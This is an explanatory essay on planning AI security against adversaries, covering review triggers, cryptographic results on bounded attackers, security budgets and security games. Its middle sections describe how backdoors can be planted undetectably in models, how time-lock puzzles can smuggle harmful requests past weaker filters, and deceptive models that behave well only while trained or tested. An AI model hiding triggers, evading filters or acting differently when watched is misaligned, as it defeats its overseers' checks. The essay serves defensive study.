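In an invented example, an attacker's strength doubles every six months, reviews are three months apart, replacing the defence takes three months, and the developer allows for a tenfold jump in strength. The defence then has to withstand an attacker 20 times as strong as the one measured. If replacing it takes 15 months, that margin rises to 80 times. A developer who can't afford a defence that strong may find it cheaper to get faster at replacing defences.

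After the lattice result, a review group of 21 cryptographers gave similar advice. They recommended using the highest security level each application can support, which leaves a margin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, they also recommended combining methods with different mathematical foundations, so that one new idea doesn't break everything, and designing systems so that people can quickly replace a broken method.

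The review needs a date because people are reluctant to reopen a settled question. Governments already set dates for replacing encryption methods, even though no existing quantum computer can break the old ones. MeriTalk reports that US agencies must change how their most important systems exchange keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. AI changes faster, so a developer that releases a new model every few months should measure again with each release, and at least once between releases because attackers' tools improve too.

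Some events should bring the review forward:

1. **Someone publicly beats the figure that the plan relies on.** Anyone still using 1,024-bit keys should have reviewed them after the September records.
2. **Someone gets in by a route that nobody measured**, as with the forged signatures or the third-party software at Anthropic.
3. **Attackers gain a new way to improve the model.** Examples are a fine-tuning service, a release of the weights or a large fall in the price of running it.
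4. **A safeguard fails in general instead of in one case**, as with a universal jailbreak.
5. **The measurement itself becomes doubtful.** A model might show signs of recognising its tests, or stop writing out the reasoning that evaluators relied on.

Rumours are harder to handle. In late November 2026, a rumour circulated that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes how the companies' silence helped it spread. The actual result concerned lattices. Anyone who reacted by delaying the move to lattice-based encryption would have relied for longer on RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. A sensible response to a rumour is to check how quickly the organisation could change its defence, but wait for evidence before changing it.

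The developer should also decide in advance what it will do if a review finds that the margin is gone. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues improves the safeguards and, if that fails, restricts access to the model. These responses are possible only while the developer still controls what it is protecting. Someone who copies encrypted messages today can keep them until a better attack exists, so the margin on the day of encryption has to last as long as the messages need to stay secret. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model whose weights are public or stolen, so it has to estimate, before release or theft, how far attackers will be able to improve the model over the years in which anyone would want to use it.

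## Find out what can be guaranteed against each kind of adversary

Measuring an adversary's limits is worth the effort only if those limits let a defence work that would otherwise fail. Mathematicians have proved how much a limit helps in a few simple settings. Most of these settings differ greatly from a deployed AI model, but the proofs show which limit matters, and it often isn't computing power.

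In these proofs, a bounded adversary is usually one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many of the proofs also assume that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but take too long to reverse, like the password hashes described earlier.

### Correcting a damaged message

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Suppose a sender uses a Reed–Solomon code, a standard type, to encode a message of 250 two-byte symbols as a block of 1,000 symbols. The code's minimum distance is 751, meaning that any two valid blocks differ in at least 751 positions.

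If noise changes 375 symbols, the damaged block still differs from every other valid block in at least 376 places, so the receiver can recover the message by picking the nearest valid block. But an adversary who can change 376 symbols can find a valid block that differs from the original in 751 places and copy 376 of the differing symbols, which leaves the result nearer to the wrong block. Unique decoding is therefore guaranteed only when the number of changed symbols is less than half the minimum distance, here about 37.5% of the block.

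Micali, Peikert and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, get past this point with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The sender adds a counter to the message, signs both and encodes the result. A 64-byte signature and an 8-byte counter take up 36 of the 250 symbols. The receiver then:

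1. lists every valid block within about 500 changes of the damaged one, which a known algorithm does quickly;
2. discards those without a valid signature;
3. keeps the one with the highest counter.

The adversary can get wrong blocks onto the list but can't sign them. It can reuse old signed messages, but their counters are lower. The receiver can now repair about 500 errors instead of 375. In general, if the message makes up a fraction $R$ of the block, the share of the block that the receiver can correct rises from $(1-R)/2$ to $1-\sqrt{R}$. Any better algorithm for making the list improves the result. A later version, *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise*, reaches $1-R$, which would be 750 errors here and would leave only as many intact symbols as the message contained. For codes made of single bits, the limit rises from a quarter of the block to just under half.

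An adversary with unlimited computing power could search for the signing key and forge a message, which would bring the limit back to 375. The guarantee also requires the sender to keep a key secret and count its messages, and the receiver to have a genuine copy of the public key. Micali and colleagues prove that in their setting, unique decoding at high error rates is impossible without the secret key, the counter or the limit on computation. Even if the adversary can compute very little, the guarantee holds only if it leaves enough of the block unchanged.

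Richard Lipton introduced this kind of bounded adversary in 1994. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) describes how a sender and receiver who share secret random data can shuffle the symbols and add a random pattern. The adversary then doesn't know where particular symbols are, so its errors do no more harm than random ones. Micali and colleagues point out that this works even against an adversary with unlimited computation if the two share enough secret data. Limiting the adversary's computation only lets the sender and receiver stretch a short secret into a long one, which is also how ordinary encryption avoids the long keys of the one-time pad.

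In *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, Silbak and Wichs construct a code that needs no shared secret or public key, only fresh random numbers chosen by the sender. If the message makes up 60% of the block, the code corrects errors in almost 40% of the block, while the limit against an adversary with unlimited computing power is 20%. They also prove that if any code of this kind beats the limit for unlimited adversaries, one-way functions exist, so the improvement depends on some problem being computationally hard.

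In the newest result, *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) construct binary codes that carry as much information against a polynomial-time adversary as is possible against random noise. If 11% of the bits may be wrong, each bit sent carries about half a bit of message. In their public-key version, the receiver can identify the message uniquely as long as fewer than a quarter of the bits are wrong. This version requires stronger assumptions than one-way functions.

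### Classifiers that a faster attacker could fool

Signatures can also protect a classifier from small, deliberate changes to its inputs. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that if one-way functions exist, an unbounded attacker succeeds far more often than a polynomial-time one against some classifiers on some tasks.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, but an attacker can fool it on 90% of inputs by changing them slightly. Garg and colleagues construct a related task in which every input comes with a signature, and a new classifier that rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. A polynomial-time attacker can't sign the altered input, so the error rate stays at about 1%. An unbounded attacker can forge the signature and still succeeds about 90% of the time.

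In the full construction, each input also carries the public key for checking its signature. An attacker might replace that key with their own, so Garg and colleagues encode it with an error-correcting code. Replacing the key would then require changing more of the input than the attacker is allowed to change. The proof therefore depends on limits to both the attacker's computation and the size of the change.

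A classifier can't always reject a suspicious input. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond to a road sign. Garg and colleagues also construct a task where the classifier must always choose between two answers. A polynomial-time attacker can hardly affect the classifier's answers, but an unbounded one can make them about as useful as a coin toss.

Real road signs don't come with signatures, and the original classifier is as easy to fool as before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computationally hard problems can help with natural tasks such as recognising images. They prove that any gap between bounded and unbounded attackers requires problems that are hard on average, if the data can be generated efficiently.

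Certified robustness methods prove that no change below a certain size will fool the classifier on a given input, however much computing power the attacker has. But somewhat larger changes can still fool it, even when the input looks the same to a person.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can use the same cryptography to hide a backdoor from the defender. A backdoor is a rule that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their application, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

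If the bank can only query the model, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier. The trigger contains a digital signature, and the model changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Seeing some triggered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof needs only secure signatures, but it doesn't cover a bank that can read the model's weights, which might notice the part that checks signatures.

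Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result for a bank with all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. They prove this for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, assuming certain lattice problems are hard, and networks with one hidden layer, assuming it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data. The proof doesn't extend to modern language models, which have many layers and a much more complicated training process.

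Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the model's answers, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the triggering change is. A company that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a larger change. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. The bank could instead supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company trained the model as agreed. This works when the bank is buying only computing power, but is much harder when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in choosing a method.

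### A game between attacker and defender

It is easier to check one input while the model is running than to certify the whole model beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class of functions.
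2. Chance picks one of the inputs, $x^*$, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide a backdoor too easily.

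Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably depends on the class's VC dimension, $d$. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $\varepsilon$ is around $1/d$ or larger, then for some classes and attacks the defender has no reliable method, because any combination of answers on those $d$ inputs looks as normal as any other.

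The defender can win by relearning the function from its own answers. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million. The defender records the function's answers on two million random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample includes an input affected by the backdoor is at most about 20%. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The proof shows that, with enough repetitions, the defender has at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

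This result also holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The guarantee is possible because the affected inputs are rare and the trigger is random. But the general method for making the predictions takes exponential time, so real defenders can't use it.

A defender limited to polynomial time still wins for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. For general circuits of polynomial size, the defender loses if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. This obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behavior, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker starts with a program whose answers look random, changes its answer only on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. Because only one answer changes, a defender with unlimited computation would almost certainly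 win, but a polynomial-time defender can do barely better than guessing.

Sometimes the defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and its inputs are uniformly random, the chance of needing 40 or more questions is less than one in a billion. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, an input that triggers it must take such a long path in the original or altered tree, so the defender rejects any input that takes a path that long. The defender only has to run the tree once, but nobody has a comparable proven method for large neural networks.

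Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors because a deceptive model might behave well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. That trigger would not be chosen at random, as it is in the game, so the game is easier for the defender than reality. But a real developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program, though it could produce a network that is hard to understand for other reasons.

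A recent extension shows that limiting the attacker's access can help more than limiting computation. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through its training labels. Such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn, because the model has to learn it from those labels. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the attacker's training.

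Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was easy, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The experiment is much closer to a deployed system than the earlier proofs are, but the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which might be available only after red-teaming or an incident. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who can edit the weights directly.

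### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model to block harmful requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models can't be made safe this way. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

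The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a certain amount of computing time to solve. The attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle, then generates an ordinary-looking prompt. The attacker encodes the puzzle in the random choices made along the way, such as which of several suitable words comes next. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

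Giving the filter more computing time doesn't help if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Ball and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts in that case, assuming one-way functions exist. The result also holds without a shared secret if public-key encryption exists. Rewriting every prompt may also fail if the hidden request is encoded in a way that survives the edits.

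Filtering the model's answers has a similar limit. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any model there is another of similar speed that gives answers that are harmful by some standard, and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard of harm.

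Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They think the result is still a warning, because theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and language models have already behaved strategically in experiments. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every untrusted model, but it doesn't show that filters fail on a particular one. A filter that takes ordinary attackers weeks to bypass may still reduce misuse considerably.

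### Which of the hard problems have fallen?

The assumptions behind these proofs don't all help the same side.

| Result | What has to be hard | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting extra errors (Micali and colleagues) | Reversing one-way functions | Defender |
| Rejecting altered inputs (Garg and colleagues) | Reversing one-way functions | Defender |
| Hiding a backdoor from queries (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Forging signatures | Attacker |
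| Hiding a backdoor from full inspection (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems, or finding a planted pattern | Attacker |
| Hiding a trigger in a circuit (Christiano and colleagues) | Reversing one-way functions and seeing through obfuscation | Attacker |
| Getting past a faster filter (Ball and colleagues) | Solving time-lock puzzles quickly | Attacker |

If one of these problems turned out to be easy, the defender could lose a guarantee or the attacker could lose a way to hide. The exponential time hypothesis, now refuted, isn't on the list, but Garg and colleagues suggest building their short signatures from one-way functions that take exponential time to reverse. The refutation rules out the simplest candidates, whose circuit size grows in proportion to input length, but somewhat weaker functions would also work.

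Anthropic's lattice attack affects lattices whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption more efficient. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, also considers the unstructured version of the problem unaffected. The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on unstructured lattices, so the attack does not undermine its assumption.

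Solving the classic time-lock puzzle means squaring a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two primes. Anyone who can factor the product can take a shortcut. The September factoring records therefore cast doubt on puzzles that use 1,024-bit products, but not on those that use 2,048-bit products.

There may be other, unpublished results. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of weaknesses in current encryption that AI companies had privately reported. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes no technical details, but it reports a US official saying that the warning concerns a different discovery from Anthropic's. Without knowing what the companies found, outsiders can't tell whether it affects any of the assumptions in the table.

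### Guarantees that don't depend on the attacker's computing power

Assuming that the adversary has limited computation is most useful when the defender holds a secret and the adversary has to search for it. For instance, a developer can sign the commands it sends to an AI agent, and the agent's software can reject any others. To get its own commands accepted, even a very capable attacker would have to steal the key, find a flaw in the software or efficiently solve a problem believed to be hard. The assumption helps much less when the adversary has hidden something and the defender has to search for it, as with a backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier.

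In that case the defender can restrict what the system is allowed to do. The bank could let its classifier approve at most 100 loans a day of up to $5,000 each, and send the rest to a person. Any backdoor that might remain could then cost the bank no more than $500,000 a day, however clever the company that planted it. This works only if software that the classifier can't change enforces the limits.

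A developer can also restrict a model's inputs. Ball and colleagues' proof requires a large variety of innocent prompts. If a model accepts only ten fixed commands, even a very simple filter can check each one against the list. The model should also keep no record of earlier commands, because several hundred in a row could encode a 2,048-bit puzzle.

Disconnecting a system goes further, because no amount of computing power can send data through a connection that doesn't exist. The NSA advises agencies to isolate and monitor systems that they can't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But somebody has to make sure that no connection remains. Arbital's password machine leaked its secret through the timing of its answers, and anyone who reads an isolated AI's output and acts on it also connects it to the outside world.

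A developer who doesn't build a system needs no assumptions about who might steal it, misuse it or be deceived by it. But not building it gives up all of its benefits and doesn't protect anyone from a similar system that someone else builds.

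## Divide the effort between threats

A developer that builds a system usually has to protect it from several adversaries with one budget. It may have red-team results for novice attackers but little more than a guess about states. How it should divide the budget depends partly on the attackers and partly on the rule it uses to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

### One budget, three rules

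A hypothetical developer has ten units of effort, each a small team working for a year. It puts $x$ units into defences against novices and the other $y$ into defences against a state. With no defences, novices would do \$50 million of damage a year. The state has a 5% chance of attacking each year, and an attack on an undefended system would cost \$1 billion, so its expected damage is also \$50 million a year. Each unit spent on novices removes about 39% of the damage they would still do. The state is much harder to stop, so each unit spent on it removes only about 5%.

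The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is

$$50e^{-0.5x}+50e^{-0.05y}.$$

To minimise the expected loss, the developer gives each unit of effort to the threat where it prevents more damage. The first unit reduces the loss by 19.7 if used against novices and by 2.4 if used against the state. But the benefit of adding effort against novices falls quickly. A sixth unit there would reduce the loss by 1.6, while a fifth unit against the state reduces it by 2.0. The best split is therefore close to even, with $x = 5.1$ units against novices and $y = 4.9$ against the state, which gives an expected loss of 43.0. Putting all the effort into novices gives 50.3, and putting it all into the state gives 80.3.

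A second rule, minimax, ignores the probabilities and picks the split whose worst possible loss is smallest. The worst case is that the state attacks, so the developer treats the 5% chance as a certainty and minimises $50e^{-0.5x}+1000e^{-0.05y}$. This puts all ten units towards defending against the state. Someone minimising expected loss would do that only if they thought the state was at least 82% likely to attack.

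Minimax regret is less extreme. It picks the split whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the developer's loss minus the smallest loss it could have had if it had known who would attack. If the developer puts all its effort into defending against the state and no state attacks, it loses 50 when it could have lost 0.3, so its regret is 49.7. If it puts all its effort into defending against novices and the state does attack, its regret is 344.

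| Rule | Units on novices | Units on the state | Loss if the state stays away | Loss if the state attacks | Expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 786 | 43.0 | 130 |
| Minimax regret | 1.6 | 8.4 | 22.8 | 679 | 55.6 | 22.4 |
| Minimax | 0 | 10 | 50.0 | 657 | 80.3 | 49.7 |
| Everything on novices, for comparison | 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 50.3 | 344 |

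Under minimax, novices do 46 more damage every year than under the first split. A state attack would do 176 less damage, but it has only a 5% chance of happening. This is a poor trade if the 5% is roughly right and the developer could survive the loss. It is easier to defend if nobody can give a credible probability, or if a loss of 1,000 would put the developer out of business. Minimizing expected loss means treating a 5% chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of 50, which few people would do.

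The minimax allocation also depends on which adversaries are on the list. Suppose the developer adds an unbounded state, which succeeds no matter how much effort goes into stopping it. The worst-case loss is now 1,000 plus whatever harm the novices do, and the developer can reduce only the novices' part. Minimax therefore puts all ten units on novices, the opposite of its earlier allocation.

### Which estimates matter most?

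Suppose the state's attack would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The best split is now 0.9 units of effort on novices and 9.1 on the state, with an expected loss of 349. Putting all the effort into novices gives an expected loss of 500, and putting it all into the state gives 353, so the ranking of the two extremes has reversed. They are equally good when the attack would cause a loss of about 2,500. Anyone who says that either the common attackers or the catastrophic ones should obviously come first is assuming something about the size of losses like this one.

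In this example, a mistake about how well the defences work matters less than a mistake about the size of the catastrophe. Suppose each unit spent on defending against the state removes 2% or 10% of the damage instead of 5%. The best split would then put 6.6 or 4.3 units on novices, respectively, but a developer that kept to 5.1 would lose less than 1 more than necessary in either case. If it kept to 5.1 when the attack would cause damage of 10,000, it would lose 46 more than necessary. The developer should therefore put more work into estimating the chance and size of the catastrophe than the exact strength of the defence.

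The exception is when effort doesn't reduce the state's chance of success at all. All three rules then put the whole budget into defending against novices, and the expected loss is 50.3, nearly all of it from the state. The developer can accept that risk or remove the asset, for instance by deleting the weights or never training the model. A developer that minimises expected loss should keep the asset only if its value to the developer is more than 50.3 a year. If the harm would fall mostly on other people, the expected loss should include their losses too.

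Often the developer doesn't know whether its defences would work against a state. If it thinks they are equally likely to work as described or to do nothing, the best split is 6.4 units on novices and 3.6 on the state. In this case, doubt about the defence reduces the best amount to spend on it, but not to zero.

### Even odds and lost causes

The exponential formula makes the first unit of effort the most valuable. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* uses a different curve for humanity's chance of solving the alignment problem. Let $a$ be the progress that researchers make and $d$ the difficulty of the problem, in the same units. The chance of success is a logistic function of the gap:

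$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

The chance of success rises with progress at a rate of $p(1-p)$, the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same small piece of work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. An advance of 0.1 units raises a 50% chance to 52.5%, but raises a 1% chance only to 1.1%. Such an advance makes little difference to a project that is almost certain to succeed without it, or to one that needs far more work to have a realistic chance.

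Researchers don't know which situation they are in, so they also have to weigh each one by its probability. Suppose someone thinks the problem has an 80% chance of being easy, in which case success is 99% likely, and a 20% chance of being hard, in which case success is 50% likely. Work that helps only in the hard case is worth $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ per unit, while work that helps only in the easy case is worth about 0.008. This person should work on the hard case, even though they think it is unlikely. The easy case would come first if they thought the hard case had less than about a 4% chance.

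This is why Shlegeris gives optimists and pessimists opposite advice about which scenarios to work on. In Yudkowsky's second dialogue, the security expert is a pessimist. She thinks a careless project is so unlikely to end up secure that small improvements to it aren't worth her time.

Her reasoning applies only to small improvements. An advance of 4.6 units would raise the chance of success from 1% to 50%, and the average gain per unit would be about eleven times that of the first small step. Someone with a very low chance of success should therefore look for a large change or work on something else. The logistic curve is also an assumption. Nobody has measured the difficulty of alignment in any units, so the calculation can't show whether a particular project is at 1% or 50%.

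Defences against states may have a similar shape, because an attacker needs only one open route and closing half of them may achieve little. Suppose, in the ten-unit example, that spending on defence against the state has no effect until it reaches eight units, and then halves the state's chance of success. Spending two units on novices and eight on the state gives an expected loss of 43.4. Spending all ten on novices gives 50.3. An even split gives 54.1, the worst of the three, because the five units spent on the state have no effect. A developer that can't afford the whole defence against the state should spend the money elsewhere.

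### How large should the budget be?

The example took the ten units as given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend in the first place. Let $v$ be the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and $L$ the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending $z$ lowers the chance of success from $v$ to $S(z,v)$. The company wants to maximise

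$$\left[v-S(z,v)\right]L-z,$$

so it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

For two broad families of curves, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget is never more than $1/e$, about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. To see why, suppose the risk falls exponentially, as in the ten-unit example, and the first dollar prevents $k$ dollars of expected loss. The best budget is then a fraction $(\ln k)/k$ of the expected loss, which peaks at $1/e$ when $k$ is about 2.7. If $k$ is 1.1, the best budget is only 9%, because each extra dollar soon prevents less than a dollar of loss. The best budget is also small when $k$ is 100, since spending 5% of the expected loss removes 99% of the risk.

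Most budgets in the model are well below the limit. Suppose a company expects to lose $200,000 to a breach, and spending $100,000 would halve the chance of one, with diminishing returns along one of Gordon and Loeb's curves. The best budget is about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss. That lowers the expected loss to about $141,000, which the company accepts.

The most vulnerable information shouldn't always get the most money. On one of their curves, with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. Below 10%, the information is already safe. Above 70%, protecting it costs too much, as when so many people know about a planned sale that somebody will probably leak it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives a different example, in which a database worth $100 million gets $4 million of protection if the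 chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if it is 80%. The example assumes that the worst weaknesses are the cheapest to fix, so the first $1 million cuts the 80% chance to 10%.

### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit depends on the shape of the curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives curves that satisfy the original assumptions and make it worth spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one condition on the curve's smoothness is relaxed, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if spending $95,000 eliminates an expected loss of $100,000, and each dollar removes the same amount of risk, then every dollar saves slightly more than a dollar, so the company should spend the full $95,000. Hausken had already found other exceptions, including curves where protection improves slowly at first.

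Baryshnikov and Lelarge showed separately that the limit holds for every "log-convex" curve. On such a curve, the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never rises. A defence that works only when it is nearly complete breaks this condition. Fixed costs can also push total spending above 37%, because Gordon and Loeb assume the company already has basic security and is deciding how much to add.

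Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a company cares only about the average outcome, which they consider unrealistic when a loss would be immense. It also covers a single threat in a single period, although *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in clusters. The 37% figure therefore doesn't justify a small budget for a developer worried about a stolen frontier model or an engineered pandemic.

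The original model also counts only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version in which the limit is 37% of the expected cost to everyone. If the expected cost of misuse of an AI model is $10 million to its developer and $90 million to other people, the limit rises from about $3.7 million to $37 million. A developer that counts only its own losses will probably spend too little on preventing misuse, since most of the victims are other people.

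### Attackers who respond to the budget

Gordon and Loeb assume the threat stays the same whatever the defender does. In Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker observes the defence and decides how often to attack. Each attempt costs the attacker money and has the same chance of success, and the attacker needs only one success.

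Suppose an attempt costs $10,000 and success is worth $100,000 to the attacker. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the attacker does best with about 1.7 attempts, since one or two will probably be enough. If the defender lowers the chance to 24%, the attacker more than doubles the effort, to about 3.7 attempts. The chance of a breach is then 63%, not the 37% a defender would predict by assuming the effort stayed the same. Below about 9.5% per attempt, the attacker gives up because attacking is no longer profitable. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering the chance that far the price of deterrence.

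A half-finished defence can therefore attract more attacks. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender should either pay the full price of deterrence, spend a certain smaller amount, or spend nothing, and that a small change in how vulnerable the system is at the start can abruptly change which choice is best. In one of their examples, the defender stands to lose $100,000 and should pay for deterrence if each attempt initially has less than about an 80% chance of success. Deterrence costs about $94,000 just below that threshold, far more than the 37% limit, but the defender should spend nothing once the chance is just above it.

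Deterrence works here because attacks cost money and the attacker wants a profit. If attacks were free, as they would be for an unbounded adversary, no finite budget would deter them. The price of deterrence is most useful for planning against gangs, because a developer can at least estimate their costs and likely gains.

### Guards, gates and human attackers

All these calculations assume that the attacker makes good decisions. Researchers have tested that assumption with Stackelberg security games. In these games, a defender with more targets than guards first commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker sees the probabilities, but not where the guards are that day, and picks a target. Software based on such games has helped plan security at Los Angeles International Airport.

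In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) turned the airport's eight terminals into an online game with eight gates and three guards. At one gate, a player won 8 points if it was unguarded and lost 3 if it was guarded. It was guarded 59% of the time, so choosing it was worth $0.41 \times 8 - 0.59 \times 3$, or about 1.5 points on average. A perfectly rational player would calculate this average for every gate and choose the gate with the highest, but about two-thirds of the real players chose a different gate.

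Quantal response is a model of such players. It assumes that people choose better targets more often, but not always. If target $i$ is worth $U_i$ to the attacker, the chance that they choose it is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better target. When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

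Yang and colleagues compared defences based on this model with a minimax defence, which assumes that the attacker will pick whichever target hurts the defender most. At least 80 people played the attacker in each version of the game. The quantal-response defences did better on average under all seven sets of rewards and penalties, but the minimax defence generally had the best worst-case result, and its results varied least from player to player. This is the same trade-off as in the ten-unit example.

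The defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker did badly by both measures, because it gave almost no protection to some targets that such an attacker would avoid. Even methods that allow for some attacker mistakes can leave targets almost unprotected. In one game, players who attacked a particular gate gained 1 point if they succeeded and lost 10 if they were caught. Two of these methods guarded the gate at most about 5% of the time, but about a tenth of the players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

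### Is it worth modelling the attacker?

A defender can also prepare for an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. A robust method called MATCH limits how much those mistakes can hurt the defender. In its standard form, if a mistake lowers the attacker's payoff by one point, it can lower the defender's by at most one point, compared with the attacker's best attack. MATCH had beaten earlier defences based on quantal response, which suggested that modelling the attacker might be a waste of effort.

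Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested this in 11,102 games played by 547 people. In their revised model, players give separate weights to the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, instead of calculating an average value for each target. The researchers estimated the weights from only 33 earlier players. Across 22 sets of rewards and penalties, the new model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other eight.

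Part of the new model's advantage came from using more information about the players. When Nguyen and colleagues built the same information into MATCH and tuned it, the new model won only five of the 22 comparisons against it and lost three. The new model was also far from a complete description of people, fitting the choices in 51% of a separate set of games, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

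They then recruited 27 experts, all current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against these players, the model did better than the perfect-rationality method in all 22 cases, and significantly better in 19. Its lead over MATCH shrank to six wins and three losses. The experts chose only slightly better than the online workers, with a $\lambda$ of 0.91 against 0.77. If one of two targets is worth a point more than the other, a perfect player would always choose it, while a player with a $\lambda$ of 0.77 would choose it 68% of the time and one with a $\lambda$ of 0.91 would choose it 71% of the time.

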